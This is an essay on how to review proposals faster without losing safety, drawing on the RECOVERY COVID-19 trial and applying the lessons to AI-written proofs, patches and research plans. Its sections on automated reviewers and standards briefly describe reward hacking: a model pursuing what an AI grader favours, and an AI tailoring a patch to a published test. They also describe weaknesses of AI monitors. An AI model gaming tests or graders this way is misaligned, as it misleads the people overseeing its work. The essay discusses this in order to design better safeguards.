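British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial within days. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the first patient joined on 19 March 2020 and 11,303 had joined by 8 June, at 176 hospitals. On 5 June, 78 days after the first patient joined, the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. Eleven days later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that they had compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. The overall death rates below come from *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, and the other rates come from *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*.

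| Patients | Died within 28 days on dexamethasone | Died within 28 days on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Not needing oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug saved about one patient in 36, an effect too small for any doctor to have noticed on a ward. A trial of 150 people would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, five times the size of the effect. RECOVERY could enroll many patients because its protocol was simple enough for busy hospitals to follow. It also compared four drugs with the same usual-care group, so it needed five groups of patients instead of the eight that four separate trials would need.

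The researchers gave up some rigour. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out that the trial had no placebo and no defined standard of usual care, and that doctors knew who was taking the drug. That knowledge could affect when a doctor sends a patient home, but doctors are unlikely to misjudge whether a patient has died. The researchers kept random assignment and a large number of patients, which mattered most for finding a small difference in deaths.

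About 120 more patients in the trial's usual-care group might have lived if everyone in that group had taken dexamethasone. But nobody knew that in March, when doctors had higher hopes for hydroxychloroquine. Giving dexamethasone to everyone might also have harmed those who didn't need oxygen. The American plasma programme enrolled nine times as many patients as RECOVERY but had no control group to show whether plasma worked.

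### What has been tried on AI proposals

Some ways of speeding up review have been tested on AI systems' work or advice. Others come from medicine, and their value for AI proposals is an educated guess.

| Measure | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | AI-written mathematics and software |
| Automated reviewers | AI-written research proposals and agents' commands |
| Showing AI advice later | Experiments with AI advice, mostly on volunteers |
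| Sorting by reversibility | The theory of option value; some use in AI products |
| Fixing the standard first | Medicine |
| Separating the reviewer from the cost of delay | Medicine |
| Starting small with a stopping rule | Medicine and ordinary software releases |

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, a person would need nearly 12 working years to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann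 Hypothesis* (2026).

Finding a proof can take more than a century, but checking one in Lean is mechanical. The computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many people are waiting for it. In the earlier model, this brings both the length of the check and the false approval rate close to zero, so skipping the check gains almost nothing.

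People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means, which is manageable for a famous conjecture but harder for software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Experts had once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) includes the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proof guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or code that gives the wrong answer without crashing. A maintainer in a hurry could easily read "proved secure" as a much broader guarantee.

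Proofs could fix a weakness in the review of AI-written patches, which is that tests try only some of the routes an attacker could take. A proof can rule out every route of a given kind.

Treatments have no such checker, because nobody can write down a full set of definitions and rules for the human body as people can for a proof. To find out whether rentosertib slows lung scarring over a year, somebody has to follow patients for a year. Policies are even harder to check, because people change their behaviour in response and may disagree about what counts as success. But a computer can check parts of these proposals. For example, it could catch the dosing error with hydroxychloroquine by comparing two concentrations.

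### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a proposal in minutes and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the clearly dangerous commands than human testers did, but deciding whether a research plan is good is much less clear-cut.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude, and the test uses 92 pairs for which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and most of the others did no better than chance. In a November rerun (Wang, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

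Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The human results should worry anyone who relies on quick expert review. Before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers working alone agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. One reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form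 a considered opinion. The objection seems fair for Fable 5, which scored only 48% when set to think less. A team could record how confident its reviewers are and give more time to proposals that nobody is sure about.

AI reviewers can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether research proposals were methodologically sound with experts' answers. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. A stricter prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If passing a weak proposal is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the stricter prompt is better when fewer than about two-thirds of the proposals are sound. One sentence in the prompt can therefore matter more than how long the review takes, and few people who rely on an automated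 reviewer will know which prompt it uses.

Good writing may hide a weak plan from reviewers. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human ones in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. A reviewer who has time to judge only the presentation will overrate them.

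The problem gets worse if the proposing system has learned what reviewers like. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's latest model is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one person's impression. A team can test its own reviewer by planting proposals with known faults in the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many the reviewer approves.

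For now, automated reviewers seem most useful for catching definite faults and deciding what people should read first. An automated reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a research plan is worth funding.

### Showing the AI's advice later

People who see an AI's answer first tend to use it as their starting point, so a reviewer could form an opinion before seeing it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested several versions of this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

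In one experiment, 80 people had to press a key if they wanted the AI's advice, and they did so in about 27% of cases. When they didn't ask, they did better on the photographs the AI had got wrong and worse on those it had got right. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as when everyone saw the advice immediately.

In another, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the AI's answer appeared with the photographs, a difference that could be due to chance.

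This design doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Counting those cases, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer slightly more often than when they saw its advice at once (2.8% of all judgements, compared with 2.1%). A second opinion helps much less if both reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely when a scientist and an AI have learned from the same papers.

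Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice when mistakes are dangerous and showing it immediately when saving time matters more. Their participants were not experts and had little at stake. They also had no time limit, but in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance under time pressure too. But for a large code change, forming an independent opinion may take as long as the whole review. It would be quicker for the maintainer to write down, before opening the AI's patch, only which parts of the program a proper fix should change.

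### Spending time on what cannot be undone

The earlier queue had 40 items a day and a reviewer with five hours, or 7.5 minutes for each item. Suppose four of the items would be impossible to reverse. The reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of those, four times as long as before, and still have five minutes for each of the other 36, which is a third less than before.

Sorting can also reduce how much work stops while an agent waits for a person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's coding agent can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for a person on consequential decisions. The person then has less reason to rush the answer.

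This method depends on sorting changes correctly, because an irreversible change mistaken for a reversible one gets five minutes of review, less than it would have had without sorting. An agent that misunderstands a task may also misjudge which of its decisions are consequential, so fixed rules are safer for obvious cases such as deleting data, sending money or treating a patient. Some changes become harder to reverse over time as other programs come to depend on them. Even a change that can be undone with one click can do permanent harm, for example by leaking a password.

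### Standards and reviewers for AI proposals

A maintainer could decide what a security patch must achieve before seeing one. For instance, it must stop both the original attack and variations that the patch's author has not seen. The second requirement matters because an AI system can tailor a patch to a published test. The vaccine standard was hard to game because it counted people who fell ill, the outcome everyone cared about. Software tests are more like a surrogate endpoint, so it makes sense to publish the standard but keep some of the tests secret.

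The person who applies the standard should preferably not be the one who suffers from the wait. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* explains that an independent committee assessed the interim results in the RECOVERY trial. Doctors who were watching patients die therefore did not have to decide when the evidence was strong enough. Similarly, a programmer who can't continue working until an agent's change goes through is a poor choice to approve it.

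Too much separation recreates the problem of the regulator who has nothing to lose by waiting. To avoid this, the job can be divided between two people. One answers for both kinds of mistake and sets the standard, taking the cost of delay into account. The other, the reviewer, only judges whether the proposal meets that standard. Many open-source projects, however, have only one volunteer and can't divide the job this way.

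### Starting small

When nobody can fully check a proposal in advance, people can try it on a small scale. If a patch runs on 1,000 machines without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because with no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. If the patch is bad, the trial harms at most 1,000 users, while a full release could harm a million.

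But 0.3% of a million users is 3,000 people, so the next rollout should go to 10,000 machines rather than to everyone. The team should also decide beforehand what would make it stop, such as two crashes in the first 1,000 installations. If it waits until the crashes happen, someone will have a schedule to keep and will argue that those crashes don't count.

Small starts reveal only the problems that appear quickly and get noticed. They would miss liver damage that appears in the second year of a treatment, or a security hole nobody has exploited yet. For security patches they can backfire, because the first release shows attackers where the flaw is while most users are still unprotected. A maintainer should instead test the patch privately, on a few machines whose owners can keep a secret, and then release it to everyone at once.
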